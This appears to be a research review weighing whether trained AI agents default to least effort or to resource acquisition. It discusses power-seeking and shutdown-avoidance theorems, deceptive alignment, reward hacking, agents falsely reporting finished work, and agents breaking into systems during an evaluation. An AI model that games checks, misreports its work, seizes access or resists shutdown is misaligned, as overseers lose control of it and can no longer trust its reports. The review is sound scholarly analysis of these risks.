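# Do trained AI agents default to minimal effort or to acquiring resources?

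## What the question asks and what counts as effort and resources

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. Most current agents are language models that developers have trained further by scoring their work. Researchers disagree about whether this training unintentionally produces agents that do as little as they can get away with or agents that gather computing power, money and access beyond what they were given. There are reports of both. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays a story about a coding agent that reported finishing a job on 80 files after opening 11. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got onto the internet and into other companies' systems without permission during a security evaluation.

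A long-standing argument in AI safety predicts that agents will acquire resources. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with many different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, including gaining resources and power. According to the expansion view, training will produce agents of that sort. According to the least-effort view, it will produce agents that do the least work that still brings the reward or ends the task. According to a third view, the apparent-success view, it will produce agents that work at looking successful, whether that takes little effort or a great deal. Testing these views against each other requires more precise definitions of "effort" and "resources" than everyday usage provides, and some understanding of how the training works.

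### How training makes an agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and score. Sutton and Barto, in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learner that nobody tells which actions to take; it has to discover by trying them which ones bring the most reward. The reward is a number. The rule by which the agent picks its next action in any situation is its policy, and training changes the policy so that it earns more. An episode is one attempt from start to score: a game, a trip through a maze, one try at fixing a bug. A later chapter of the same book, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, defines the return, the total that the agent should maximize, as the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode:

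$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$

Here T is the last step. After it everything resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended.

Effort appears nowhere in that sum unless a designer puts it there. One of the chapter's examples is a robot that loses a point for every step it spends in a maze before escaping. Remove the penalty, pay only for the escape, and a direct route earns exactly what a wandering one does. (Many systems also discount later rewards, which puts a milder price on delay.)

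Developers first pretrain a language model, without rewards, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual next steps. Developers fine-tune the model to imitate example answers written by people. In preference training, people or other models then judge the model's answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer, often using a reward model that has learned to predict their judgments. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.

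During RL, the language model is the policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model already assigns a probability to every possible next token, so training only adjusts those probabilities, usually based on one score at the end. The simplest method samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with a baseline. It then makes the tokens in the better responses more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Every token in a successful attempt is reinforced equally, including those that contributed nothing.

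Training an agent takes longer episodes than preference training, where an episode is one prompt and one response. In what Zhang and colleagues call agentic RL, the model acts over many steps and sees only part of its surroundings. It can write text or call a tool that searches the web, runs code or changes a file. It receives a reward for completing the task, and sometimes smaller rewards for progress. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists termination, or deciding when an attempt is over, alongside reward design as part of setting up the problem. This matters here because an agent that can end its own episode can stop early.

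### Three things people call laziness

Suppose an agent has 200 invoices to check against bank records. It might check every invoice and report each result in one line, or check 40 and stop. Or it might discover that the script checking its work reads only the column marked "reconciled", and fill that column with ticks. These are different behaviours and need different evidence, though people would call any of them lazy.

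Using few steps or tokens is not a fault in itself. If all 200 checks are right, a short report is better than a long one. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, use "laziness" to mean that a model cuts its response off too soon or complies with only some parts of a request. In an agent, this often takes the form of premature stopping, where it ends the work although it could continue. The ticked column is a shortcut and a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Nolan interviewed, called reward hacking a sort of laziness that follows the path of least resistance. Reward hacking may be lazy, but it doesn't have to be, since an agent could spend hours finding a way around a test of work that would take twenty minutes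 to do honestly. This report therefore uses "effort minimization" more narrowly, to mean doing the least work that still brings the reward or ends the task. Whether omissions and shortcuts are instances of it is an open question at this stage.

These behaviors are lazy only if the agent could have done better. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests whether models write to a requested length, counts a strategy as lazy when a model refuses a long task outright, or gives only an outline or a fragment, for reasons other than its inherent limits. Those reasons are hard to determine. Ma and Liu tried to do so by giving models the same prompts twice, once plainly and once with an added instruction to be as exhaustive as possible, and comparing the length and coverage of the answers. If material appears only in the second answer, the model could have included it in the first. The idea is sound, but they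 also raised the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, in the second condition, so differences between the answers can't be attributed to the instruction alone.

Similar tests would work for the other two senses. If an agent spends few tokens and gets things wrong, a tester can give it a larger allowance, tell it to use the extra tokens, and see whether the answers improve. If it takes a shortcut, the tester can close the shortcut and run the task again. An agent that then does the job properly could have done so the first time, but one that fails may have had no other way to get the reward. It is harder to separate inability from low effort when an agent can check any single invoice but loses its place somewhere after the sixtieth. That looks like premature stopping, but asking the agent to try harder might not help.

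### Three levels of resource acquisition

One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. At any moment it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when its battery is low, go home and recharge. Recharging gains it energy, but nobody would call that seeking power. Similarly, an agent that uses its whole token allowance, or starts helper agents that the task provides, is using more within the task. This is the mildest level, and it doesn't count as resource acquisition under a strict definition, which requires gaining compute, money, access, credentials or helpers beyond what the agent was given.

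The strict definition applies once an agent takes access beyond what the task gave it. For example, an agent might find a password and use it to read a server it wasn't given access to, because the answer is there. That is a serious breach, but the agent may have no use for the server once it has the answer.

An agent goes further when it builds lasting power, for example by keeping the password, creating an account that will survive the end of the task, or moving money somewhere it can draw on later. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Roughly, an agent's power is the best return it could get from its current state, averaged over many possible reward functions. By this measure, money gives an agent more power than the answer key to one exam, even if the key is very valuable for that exam.

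The definition suggests testing whether something an agent takes would still be useful for a different task. A stolen password can pass this test even if the agent took it only to get one file. What the agent does with the password after it has the file is better evidence of why it took the password.

### One episode or a lifetime

The can-collecting robot also shows that the best action can depend on how many steps of reward an agent counts. Suppose each can is worth one point, searching brings three cans on average, and waiting brings one. Searching on a low battery runs it flat half the time, in which case the robot collects no cans and loses three points for a rescue. With a low battery and one step left, the robot should wait, which earns 1, because searching averages 0 and recharging earns nothing. With two steps left, it should recharge and then search, which earns 3 on average, compared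 with 2 if it starts by waiting or searching. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the extra step alone makes stocking up on charge better than idling.

For a trained system, the relevant time span is the one over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize, which Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls the incentivized episode. For example, a six-month training run cannot have punished a model for neglecting what happens in the seventh month. The incentivized episode may differ from what engineers call an episode, but it limits what training directly rewards.

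An agent that minimizes effort within one episode gets to the reward, or to the end, and stops, but minimizing effort over a lifetime could mean doing a great deal of work now. In *The peril of laziness lost*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) admires good programmers for labouring over a clean design to save their future selves time, and complains that language models lack this virtue because "Work costs nothing to an LLM." That is too strong as a general claim, since a designer can penalize every step, as in the maze. But it fits the distinction between time spans, because a model that piles up redundant code and a model that abandons a job early may both be failing to count any effort beyond the present episode.

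An agent that did count it might automate its work, recruit helpers, or prevent anyone from giving it more to do. Effort minimization and resource acquisition would then predict the same behavior. Training does not directly encourage such far-reaching goals, but Carlsmith allows that they could arise anyway, for instance if developers use short-term feedback to train a model meant for long-term work.

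### Ideal policies and trained ones

An optimal policy is one that no other policy could beat on a given reward. Turner and colleagues proved results about such policies in simplified environments with finitely many states. They acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

Alexander Turner later grew more doubtful about how people infer behaviour from reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought and action led to it, and that the agent need not come to want reward. A robot rewarded for putting trash in the can may simply learn habits about handling trash. The theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy assume a learner that explores far more thoroughly than any real one could, since an agent that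 tried every action once would soon destroy itself. The essay covers a family of methods that includes the one described above, but it leaves open what changes when RL starts from a pretrained language model, as it does for the agents at issue here.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the power-seeking theorems to trained agents. They assume that training leaves the agent with a goal, and that this goal is drawn at random from all those consistent with its behaviour in training. With some further assumptions, the theorems then apply in sufficiently new situations. Anyone who doubts that trained agents have goals in this sense can reject the argument at its first assumption.

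The same caution applies to the least-effort view. If an agent loses a point for every step, an optimal policy takes no unnecessary steps. A trained policy may still take many, because attempts that scored well in training included them. A proof that stopping early is optimal would tell us about the incentive, but we would still have to observe the agent to learn whether it stops early.

### What would count as evidence

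The strongest evidence for the expansion view would be an agent that takes resources it was not given and does not need to finish its task, keeps them afterwards, and does this across very different tasks. Breaking into a server to solve an otherwise impossible problem is weaker evidence, because an agent trained only to get reward in the current episode might do the same.

The least-effort view predicts that an agent will reduce its effort to the lowest level that maintains its score, and will stay there even when it could use more time and compute without penalty. An agent that stops with most of its allowance unused, on work it can demonstrably do, is good evidence for this view. An agent that works for hours on a problem it cannot solve is evidence against it, if it could have stopped without penalty. Such persistence, the tendency to keep trying when a task is hard or seems impossible,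 still falls short of resource acquisition.

If agents pursue apparent success, they should work carefully where someone will check and less carefully elsewhere. The least-effort view predicts something similar, because unchecked work is the easiest to skip, and both views fit a half-done job reported as complete. Their predictions differ when looking successful takes a lot of effort. Suppose an agent has checked 40 of 200 invoices and can end the task by admitting this, with no loss of reward. An effort minimizer should do so, while an agent that pursues apparent success might write a long and convincing report on the 160 it didn't check.

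## The case that capable agents acquire resources by default

The expansion view started as an argument about hypothetical machines, years before anyone trained a language model to use tools. Researchers have since proved theorems meant to make that argument precise, but philosophers dispute how much those theorems establish about agents that someone might build.

### Drives and convergent reasons

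In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. His "drives" are tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have, whatever its design, unless something explicitly counteracts them. A system that pursues a goal has reason to model its own workings and improve itself. As it improves, it will clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a numerical score), and its choices will become more like those of the rational agent in economic theory. Such an agent will protect its utility function from changes and itself from damage. It will also acquire resources and use them efficiently.

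A later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to hurry, because it can use resources for longer if it acquires them early, and rivals could take them first if it waits.

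An agent with Omohundro's drive toward efficient use of resources can look like one that minimizes effort. Suppose each has 100 hours of computing time and a task that takes 20. The efficient agent would waste nothing on any single step, but it would use the other 80 hours to check its work or prepare for whatever comes next, if that served its goal. The effort minimizer would stop after 20. A tester who saw only a short, economical solution couldn't tell which agent produced it without looking at what the agent did with the remaining time.

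Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, based the argument on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for many different final goals, and Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Although the first thesis seems to make intelligent machines unpredictable, the second lets an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goal guess some of what it will try to get along the way. Bostrom expects such guesses to work better for more intelligent agents, which are more likely to notice what would help them.

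Self-preservation is the simplest case. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often advance that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason to keep existing even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. However, if an agent's goal is a high score in the current episode, the argument for self-preservation gives it a reason to survive until the episode ends but not beyond.

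Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal, such as solving the Riemann hypothesis, would want to use the resources that people depend on. It would also recognize that people object to this, so it would treat them as a threat to its goal. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that instrumental convergence gives us reason to expect existential catastrophe as the default outcome of creating such a machine. The philosopher Gallow later used decision theory to examine this claim in *Instrumental Divergence*.

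Some critics object that people seek power because evolution selected for it, and that machines have no such history. Carlsmith answers in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the argument depends on power being useful for pursuing objectives, whoever has them, and not on machines resembling people. He finds another version of the objection stronger, which is that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately try to create agents that don't seek power, and that this might not be very hard. He still expects systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives to have incentives to seek power by default.

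### Measuring power

Bostrom's thesis refers to "a wide range of final goals" but offers no way to count them. Turner and colleagues supplied one. They treat a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of a simple environment, and they ask what an optimal agent would do under many reward functions at once. Their measure of power is the average optimal value of a state, with two corrections:

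$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$

Here s is the agent's current state, and R is a reward function drawn from a distribution D. V* is the optimal value, the largest total reward under R that the agent could expect starting from s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the further off they are, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. E is the average over all the reward functions in D.

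The first correction subtracts R(s), the reward for being in the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The second multiplies by the fraction in front, which keeps POWER on the same scale as the reward for a single step. Otherwise, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

### One outcome against three

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads only to outcome A, while going right leads to a hub where the agent can choose B, C or D. The agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches. Only the outcomes carry rewards, and delay doesn't reduce them. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. For example, it could be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

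Nothing distinguishes the four outcomes in advance, so each has a one in four chance of being the best. The best outcome lies past the hub in 3 of 4 cases, and in those cases an optimal agent goes right. The hub also has more POWER than A. An agent at A gets 1/2 on average, while an agent at the hub can take the highest of three draws, which averages 3/4. (This average matches the 3 in 4 chance because the distribution is uniform.) Most agents therefore go to the hub to reach another outcome, even if they don't value the hub itself.

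Turner and colleagues argued from symmetry so that their result wouldn't depend on a guess about how rewards are distributed. A reward function that favours going left might give 10 to A, 6 to B, 3 to C and 0 to D. Swapping A's reward with B's, C's or D's makes going right the best move. The same swaps work for any reward function that favours left, so each one has three rearrangements that favour right, and no two left-favouring functions share any of these. Of the 24 ways to arrange four different rewards over the four outcomes, 6 put the highest reward at A and 18 put it beyond the hub.

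The general theorem compares the futures available after two moves. If the futures after the first move include a copy of the futures after the second, with the same structure but different states, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first move as favour the second. This holds only if the agent can't reach those futures by a third route. "At least as many" is a weaker guarantee than three to one, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later proved a version with a ratio. If n different swaps each turn a preference for the smaller set of futures into a preference for the larger one, and never produce the same result twice, then at least n times as many rearrangements favour the larger set.

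The same counting argument applies to shutdown. Researchers often model shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, whereas an agent that keeps running can reach many states. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a game-over screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other states the agent could end up in. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score. This result applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

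Even within the model, the best move doesn't always lead to more power. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second move is nevertheless optimal twice as often as the first, so seeking more power is suboptimal for most reward functions in that environment.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

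Those theorems are about optimal policies, and trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. An agent's decisions come from some process, such as planning or training, that has an adjustable input, such as a reward function. The process is retargetable if, whenever one setting of that input leads to the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging the input would lead to the larger set instead. Their counting theorem requires only this condition, so it covers agents that maximize reward, some simple learners and, trivially, an agent that picks outcomes at random. It doesn't cover an agent that makes the same choice whatever the input, so it would not apply if training produced agents that stopped early no matter what their designers rewarded.

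Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the condition with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many deadly traps and few rewards. DQN, an early deep RL method, can't train an agent that leaves the first room. Changing the value of the game's keys and swords makes no difference, because the agent never finds out what lies outside. A method called Go-Explore searches much more thoroughly, so changing the value of the items could send its agent almost anywhere in the level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that RL methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that the agents of 2022 were not dangerous in this way because they couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions.

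Defenders of the expansion view can therefore say that an agent that took nothing beyond what it was given may have been unable to take more. This explanation gets weaker as agents become able to find and use credentials, so the view becomes easier to test over time. If agents with that ability still leave credentials alone, inability can't be the reason.

An appendix to the earlier paper by Turner and colleagues considers agents that can't find the optimal policy. Its example is a room with an astronomical number of buttons, two of which open valuable doors. Under the formal definition, an agent in that room has a lot of power because an optimal policy would press the right button, but a real learner would almost certainly never find that button. If POWER counts only the best policies the agent knows, the learner might have more power in a simpler room where it can find every door, and it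 gains power by learning more about its surroundings.

Krakovna and Kramar start from the set of goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level while the agent was being trained, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted its behaviour equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

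Such an agent may face a state it never met in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. The rewards of states it never visited made no difference in training, so rearranging them always gives another goal compatible with its training. If a goal makes shutting down the best choice, the reward of the shutdown state can be swapped with that of a state to which the agent could keep returning. Carrying on then becomes the better choice, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward repeatedly instead of once. With n states to which the agent could keep returning, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals make avoiding shutdown the better choice, which is at least 90% when n is nine.

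Besides a randomly chosen goal, the proof assumes that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it knew in training, that no state carries a negative reward, and that the agent is patient enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single large reward. The first assumption is hard to reconcile with an agent that meets the same kinds of files and web pages at work as it did in training. Patience also matters in the one-against-three example. If outcomes beyond the hub arrive one step later than A, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, going right is best in 67.5% of cases instead of 75%. If the factor is two thirds, each move is best in half of cases.

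Neither paper explains why developers wouldn't train the tendency away. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that training might fail because a capable agent with broad, misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. Behaving well would earn it high reward, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind that behaviour. The agent might seek power openly only once it recognized that training was over. This explains how such goals could survive training, but only if the agent has already acquired them.

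### Whether counting goals predicts anything

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, first argues that Bostrom's thesis leaves a gap, because an agent may not pursue power even when power would raise its chances of achieving its goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Much of his case concerns a second gap, between pursuing some power and pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently, since his target is the argument for existential catastrophe. An agent could take money or access that nobody gave it and still fall far short of causing a catastrophe.

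Some of his objections do apply to this more modest claim. One is that the theorems of Turner and colleagues establish a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown, not a tendency to acquire resources. That the first tendency leads to the second is the conjecture mentioned above.

An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad also examines, deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent spends resources in each to bring about the states it prefers. The agent will strip a region it is indifferent to if it can get more out than it puts in and the proceeds are useful elsewhere. It will also strip a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in that region. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to his own indifference to the welfare of coffee beans. The result depends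 on how much weight the agent gives each region, and designers could give a high weight to the one where people live. The agent would then have reason to bring resources into that region from elsewhere.

Thorstad similarly objects that counting rearrangements of a reward function ignores the fact that someone chose the reward. For example, an agent that meets an old lady could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would favour something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to harm her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards that don't encourage bad power-seeking may be hard to find.

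Krakovna and Kramar's result gives defenders a better reply. Designers choose the reward, but the reward only constrains what the agent does in situations that come up in training, and several goals may fit that behaviour equally well. Whether the counting argument applies then depends on how trained agents generalize. It applies if they pick among the compatible goals more or less at random, but not if they tend to carry over the caution or helpfulness they showed in training. The theorem assumes the first case, so it can't be evidence for it.

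Thorstad also uses the counting method to argue against it. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and by the same theorem the agent does best by going in under most reward functions. Defenders of the method might answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. But then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents will do, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown also loses its support. If defenders instead accept that agents would go in, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

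A defender could count only differences that might matter to an agent with a plausible goal, rather than counting all states. Money and computing power open up many more of these differences than counting sheep does. This seems reasonable, but it requires knowing what agents are likely to care about, and the theorems were appealing because they didn't require that knowledge.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the models are too simple. They give agents enough skill to overpower humanity but describe their thinking with basic reinforcement learning, which leaves the agents no way to consider reasons against doing so. Turner and Tadepalli's shift from optimality to retargetability partly addresses this, since it allows for many ways of making decisions. But they acknowledge that applying retargetability to advanced agents with internal goals is speculative.

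### Random desires and the timing problem

Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. Such an agent is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping the desires it has, and, as Thorstad reports, toward keeping its options open. None of these is a bias toward acquiring power. Agents with different desires will often want different things from the same situation, so knowing that they are rational is of little help in predicting what they will choose. A preference for keeping options open is also different from a preference for taking over. Getting rid of people, for instance, would close off some options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

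One reply is that considering only random desires leaves out the fact that people will exchange money, energy and computing power for many other things. An agent has no reason to prefer a red button or a blue one until it knows what each does. If one pays out money, agents with very different desires will press it because they can spend the money on almost anything. The prediction then depends on what an agent can get for resources in its surroundings, so it will be stronger in an open economy than in a sealed test environment with nothing to buy.

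Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge one of the biases that Gallow accepts. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that a rational agent needn't preserve its goals. A goal gives an agent reasons to take the means to it only while the agent has the goal, so an agent that drops its goal is at no point failing to take the necessary means to a goal it has. Bostrom's argument suggests the reply that an agent deciding whether to drop its goal still has it, and a future in which the agent lacks that goal looks worse by the goal's standard. Whoever is right, the objection affects how long an agent would go on seeking power more than whether it would start, because an agent that will keep its goal for only one afternoon can still use extra computing power that afternoon.

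### Power that agents can and can't rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. Tarsney models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each plan gives each outcome some probability, and the agent has more power when its available plans offer a wider range of these probabilities. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

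If one position offers every prospect that another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger range of prospects surrounds the smaller on all sides, the agent is practically certain to choose the position with the larger range. Tarsney suggests that gaining an all-purpose resource, such as money, energy or computing power, could have this second effect because it improves the agent's chances whatever it is trying to do, though he admits that this is an idealization. An agent would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position, so the result does more than break ties.

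Gallow warned that one can make it true by definition that power is valuable, for instance by defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends without losing anything. Tarsney replies that his results, though elementary, aren't tautologies, and that they support more specific claims about survival and information. A destroyed agent can do nothing, and a surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing. Free information can't hurt, because the agent can always ignore it.

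But most real choices close off some options while opening others, and then there may be no fact about which position has more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, shown here with four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Predicting which position an agent would choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

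An agent's behavior becomes easier to predict as it gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Such an agent would therefore be inclined to seek absolute power if it had a good chance of succeeding, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt meant giving up a great deal. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing agents, like the present one, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing power carries risks and rules out a quiet life. In such a world, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

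The exception for agents with good prospects could cover a lot of ordinary work. If an agent already has a 99% chance of finishing its task and values nothing else, extra resources could raise that chance by at most one percentage point. An agent has much more reason to acquire resources if its goal has no upper limit or if it may well fail to achieve it.

### The missing price of effort

In the basic theorem of Turner and colleagues, rewards depend on states and actions carry no penalty, so going to the hub takes no more effort than going to A. A penalty for going right would make the hub the better choice under fewer than 3 in 4 reward functions, and a large enough penalty would make going left better under most of them.

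Adding states that record how much work the agent has done isn't enough, because the counting argument would rearrange their rewards along with all the others. Hard work would then earn a bonus about as often as a penalty. A consistent penalty on work, like the point that the maze robot loses at every step, would be one unusual arrangement among many. Krakovna and Kramar's proof doesn't allow negative rewards, so it excludes such penalties. This matters for their conclusion because an agent that loses a point for every step it keeps running has a reason to shut down.

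In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent strips a region of resources only if it gets back more than it uses. The model counts the resources used but not any reluctance to act. Omohundro's definition allows for such reluctance, because he defines a drive as a tendency that holds unless something counteracts it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* page describes rare "pathological cases" that might not pursue the usual intermediate goals, including an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. According to the least-effort view, ordinary training produces something close to this case. Whether such an agent would stay harmless as it became more capable is a separate question.

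## The case that trained agents settle for the least effort

The least-effort view starts from the disadvantages of effort, which the theorems about power leave out. The computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal (2025) gives the fullest statement of this view in *How AI may become deceitful, sycophantic... and lazy*. The essay argues that current training encourages agents to fabricate results to impress the people in charge, to flatter them, and to cut corners. It responds to a chapter by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who argue that some AI systems will learn to deceive people and may go on to disempower humanity. They and titotal largely agree about deception, but titotal expects most of it to hide poor work.

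### The mouse in the maze

The essay's main illustration is a researcher who wants to produce mice that are good at solving mazes. The researcher puts a mouse at one end and cheese at the other, and times how long the cheese takes to disappear. The walls have a few weak points that a mouse can squeeze through, but the researcher doesn't know this and can't see into the maze during a run. A mouse that solves the maze takes a long, winding route. A mouse that has learned only to push through a weak wall reaches the cheese in seconds, so the researcher keeps that one and trains it further. If the researcher later finds and blocks that hole, the mice will use another, and they have to learn the maze only when every useful hole is closed.

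Two pressures favor the cheating mouse. Stumbling on a weak wall is easier than learning a whole maze, and training can only reinforce what a learner has tried. The researcher also selects for speed, so taking longer counts against a mouse. If the researcher recorded only whether the cheese disappeared, mice would still tend to find the hole first, but a mouse that already knew the winding route would gain nothing by switching.

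A solution that is easy to find also isn't always quick to carry out. Suppose an agent has to change one word in a software project. It could always read the entire project first, a simple habit that works almost everywhere. It might learn this habit in training well before it learned to judge how much reading a job needs. According to *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026), many agents work this way when they are uncertain, gathering as much context as possible and trying to eliminate every conceivable risk, even if the task is just to find and replace a keyword. The claim that training finds easy solutions first therefore supports the least-effort view only where the easy solution is also the quick one, as it is in the maze.

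### Selection for low cost

The essay's second step is to argue that developers' repeated choices would favor models that use fewer resources. Developers pay for data, computing power and electricity, and their customers want quick, cheap answers. titotal imagines a company choosing between two models that seem equally good at coding. Model H works honestly, while Model D puts some of its resources into copying other people's code and flattering the user. If H costs twice as much to train and takes twice as long to respond, the company will probably drop it.

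Only part of that cost depends on how hard an agent works. A company can make a model cheaper by shrinking it or running it on better hardware, and the model may still check every invoice it receives. The argument holds only if models also become cheaper by skipping work.

The example also depends on the two models seeming equally good. Suppose D costs $1 per job and finishes half of its jobs, while H costs $2 and finishes nine out of ten. If finding and repairing a failed job costs $5, the average job costs $3.50 with D and $2.50 with H, so a customer who keeps track should pay for H. If nobody notices the failures, D looks as good as H at half the price. Whether selection favors low cost or finished work therefore depends largely on how well people can check the results. titotal accepts much of this, and expects faster progress in parts of mathematics, where a program can check the answer,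 than in fields such as political science, where feedback is slow and experts disagree.

*Laziness in AI*, a forum post that proposes making AI lazy on purpose, raises a similar conflict. At any time, half of the AI's utility would depend on not exceeding some threshold of work in the next hour. One commenter objects that nobody could get such a system to do anything very complex or clever. If that's right, developers who wanted difficult work done would have a reason to remove the laziness. The post also assumes that an AI with almost any goal would want more power unless someone added a penalty for work, so it doesn't present laziness as the default.

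Measurements of how many tokens agents use also count against a general tendency to do the least. Some models have a setting for how much effort to put in. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) looked only at tasks that a given model solved at every setting, where extra effort couldn't improve the result. The models still used far more tokens at higher settings. A model that minimized effort would have used only as many tokens as the task needed, whatever the setting. Developers may have trained the models to treat the setting as an instruction to think for longer, in which case the extra tokens were part of what earned the reward. But then the amount of effort depends on what developers ask for, rather than defaulting to the lowest level that works.

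One result from the same experiment shows that "least effort" is hard to define, because reducing the agent's thinking made it do more work overall. At the "none" setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at the "low" setting, and cost 4.58 times as much.

### What people lie about

The essay also argues from human behavior. People call in sick to get a day off, pretend to be busy, and tick a box saying they have read terms and conditions when they haven't. Such lies are far more common than lies told to help take over the world. Because language models learn by imitating human writing, titotal expects them to imitate people's flaws as well as their good qualities.

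Some critics of the expansion view object that people seek power because evolution selected for it. The same kind of objection applies to the case for least effort, because people slack off for reasons that a language model doesn't have. They get tired and bored, and they may have little to gain from hard work, since, as titotal points out, the profits from an employee's extra effort go to the shareholders. A model could still copy slacking from human writing, but it could also copy diligence, which is common there too. titotal says that science relies on most scientists being rigorous and committed to the truth. The argument from imitation therefore makes faked work a more likely starting point than megalomania, but it doesn't make faked work more likely than honest work.

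titotal offers examples from 2025 and earlier as indications and not as proof. Many of them involve flattery, or models that had already seen the answers to a test in their training data. One comes closer to laziness. An agent's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of a set of programming tasks that would each take a person about an hour, but none of the code that passed was good enough to use without further work. This fits the least-effort view, but it also fits an agent that couldn't write better code. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes newer models that stop early and say they have finished, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, so the same doubt applies.

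### The dispute over wide-scoped goals

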